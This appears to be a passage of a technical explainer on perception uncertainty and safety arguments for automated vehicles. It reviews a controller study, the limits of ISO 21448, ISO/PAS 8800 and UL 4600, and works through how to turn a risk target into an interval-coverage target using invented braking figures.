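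*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares a controller that plans with a bound on perception error against one that plans as if its observations were perfect. In 750 runs per controller with a simulated car, the controller that used the bound violated a safety constraint in 1.6% of runs, and the other did so in 6.5%. With a simulated four-propeller drone, neither controller violated a constraint. The controller that uses the bound can also choose a path through places where its estimates are more accurate. In a simple test of this, violations fell from 9.9% to zero.

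Leeman and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the error bound does, and they say the bound is most reliable near the calibration data. The bound depends on the vehicle's position rather than on the current image, so unexpected fog would not widen it. For a new environment, they recalibrate the bound without retraining the network, but recalibration requires new cases with known positions.

### What the standards leave to the developer

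Safety standards require or guide developers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the main standards for automated driving do not specify a level of coverage that would be enough to show this.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its specification or performance is insufficient. This includes an intact camera whose network gives overconfident distances, while a broken camera falls under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 applies where a vehicle's awareness of its surroundings comes from complex sensors and algorithms, at every level from driver assistance to full automation. It offers a general framework for arguing that a system is safe, and guidance on design, testing and activities once vehicles are on the road. A new edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

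ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this approach to machine learning. It has clauses on requirements for managing uncertainty, defining the inputs a system must handle, and designing metrics and thresholds. Others cover quantitative targets, collecting data from vehicles in use, and periodically re-evaluating the safety argument. But its introduction says it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk, because applications differ widely and the technology changes quickly, so each project has to build its own argument. ISO also says the document doesn't cover the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, which produce most of the intervals discussed here.

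UL 4600, a standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, lists the topics a safety case must address. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a product is acceptably safe. UL's *Intent and key principles* states that the standard contains no performance criteria, pass/fail criteria for safety or acceptable risk levels. UL calls its requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects design teams to add topics to suit their operational design domain, the conditions in which the product is meant to work.

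*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for vehicles that drive themselves without constant supervision, and treats UL 4600 and ISO 5083 as complements. A developer who follows all four documents still has to decide which intervals matter, what coverage they need and how to demonstrate it.

### From a risk target to a coverage target

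A developer can choose the coverage by first deciding how often harm is acceptable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a vehicle meets a stationary car at the limit of its stopping distance once every 10,000 km, and the developer permits distance errors to cause one late braking in 10 million km. The vehicle has 1,000 such encounters in 10 million km, so the car can be nearer than the lower end of the interval in at most one of them.

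With Gaussian errors and a standard deviation of 2 m, the lower end must then be 3.09 standard deviations, or 6.2 m, below the estimate. The vehicle has to start braking at an estimated distance of 49.5 m instead of 46.6 m. The upper end does not affect this target, so a separate requirement about unnecessary braking can determine it.

Supporting this claim takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure, by the rule of three. At one encounter per 10,000 km, that means 30 million km of ordinary driving. Staging encounters on a test track is much faster, but the result applies only to test tracks unless the developer can show that errors on real roads are similar.

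### What a safety argument should state

The claim "Our distance intervals have 99.9% coverage" does not support a braking decision, because it omits what the developer counted and where. Suppose a developer stages 3,000 encounters, each on a separate drive, and gets the following results.

| Weather | Encounters | Car not detected | Car nearer than the lower end | Share without a valid lower end |
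|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2,600 | 4 | 3 | 0.27% |
| Rain | 400 | 5 | 9 | 3.5% |
| All | 3,000 | 9 | 12 | 0.70% |

The failure rate here is per encounter with a stationary car, not per image, because a vehicle brakes once per encounter however many images it takes. Any statement of it must also specify the range of speeds and distances, the roads, the mix of weather, the camera and its mounting, and the version of the network. If rain made up half of these encounters instead of 13%, the overall failure rate would be 1.9%.

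Failures are 13 times as common in rain as in dry weather. The developer should choose groups like these before the test, report the failure rate for each, and set a limit on the rate for the worst group as well as for the average.

Counting the nine undetected cars as failures raises the failure rate from 0.40% of detected cars to 0.70% of all encounters, which is the relevant figure for braking.

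Allowing for sampling error, the 95% range for the rate is about 0.4% to 1.1% overall and 2% to 6% in rain. Both ranges are far above the permitted 0.1%, so the prediction intervals fail the target. The ranges are valid only if each encounter comes from a separate drive.

**Response to unfamiliar inputs.** The argument has to cover how the vehicle recognises conditions outside the test, such as snow, what it does then, and how often this happens in ordinary driving. It should also include the number of known failures the detector would have caught. Yun and Azizan's results are a reason to include how often the response leaves the vehicle stuck.

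Slowing down is often a better response than guessing a new interval width. At 20 m/s, slowing by 1 m/s shortens the stopping distance by nearly 4 m. At 15 m/s, the vehicle needs 26.3 m to stop, so it could still avoid a car that it estimates to be 45 m away even if the car were actually 18 m closer. For this, the developer needs only a limit that the error is very unlikely to exceed, not the correct interval. But slowing down does not help with a car that the network fails to detect, and the vehicle has to slow down before it gets close to the other car.

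The safety argument also needs to state when it stops being valid. After a change to the camera mount, lens or network version, the developer should take new measurements before relying on the old coverage figures again.
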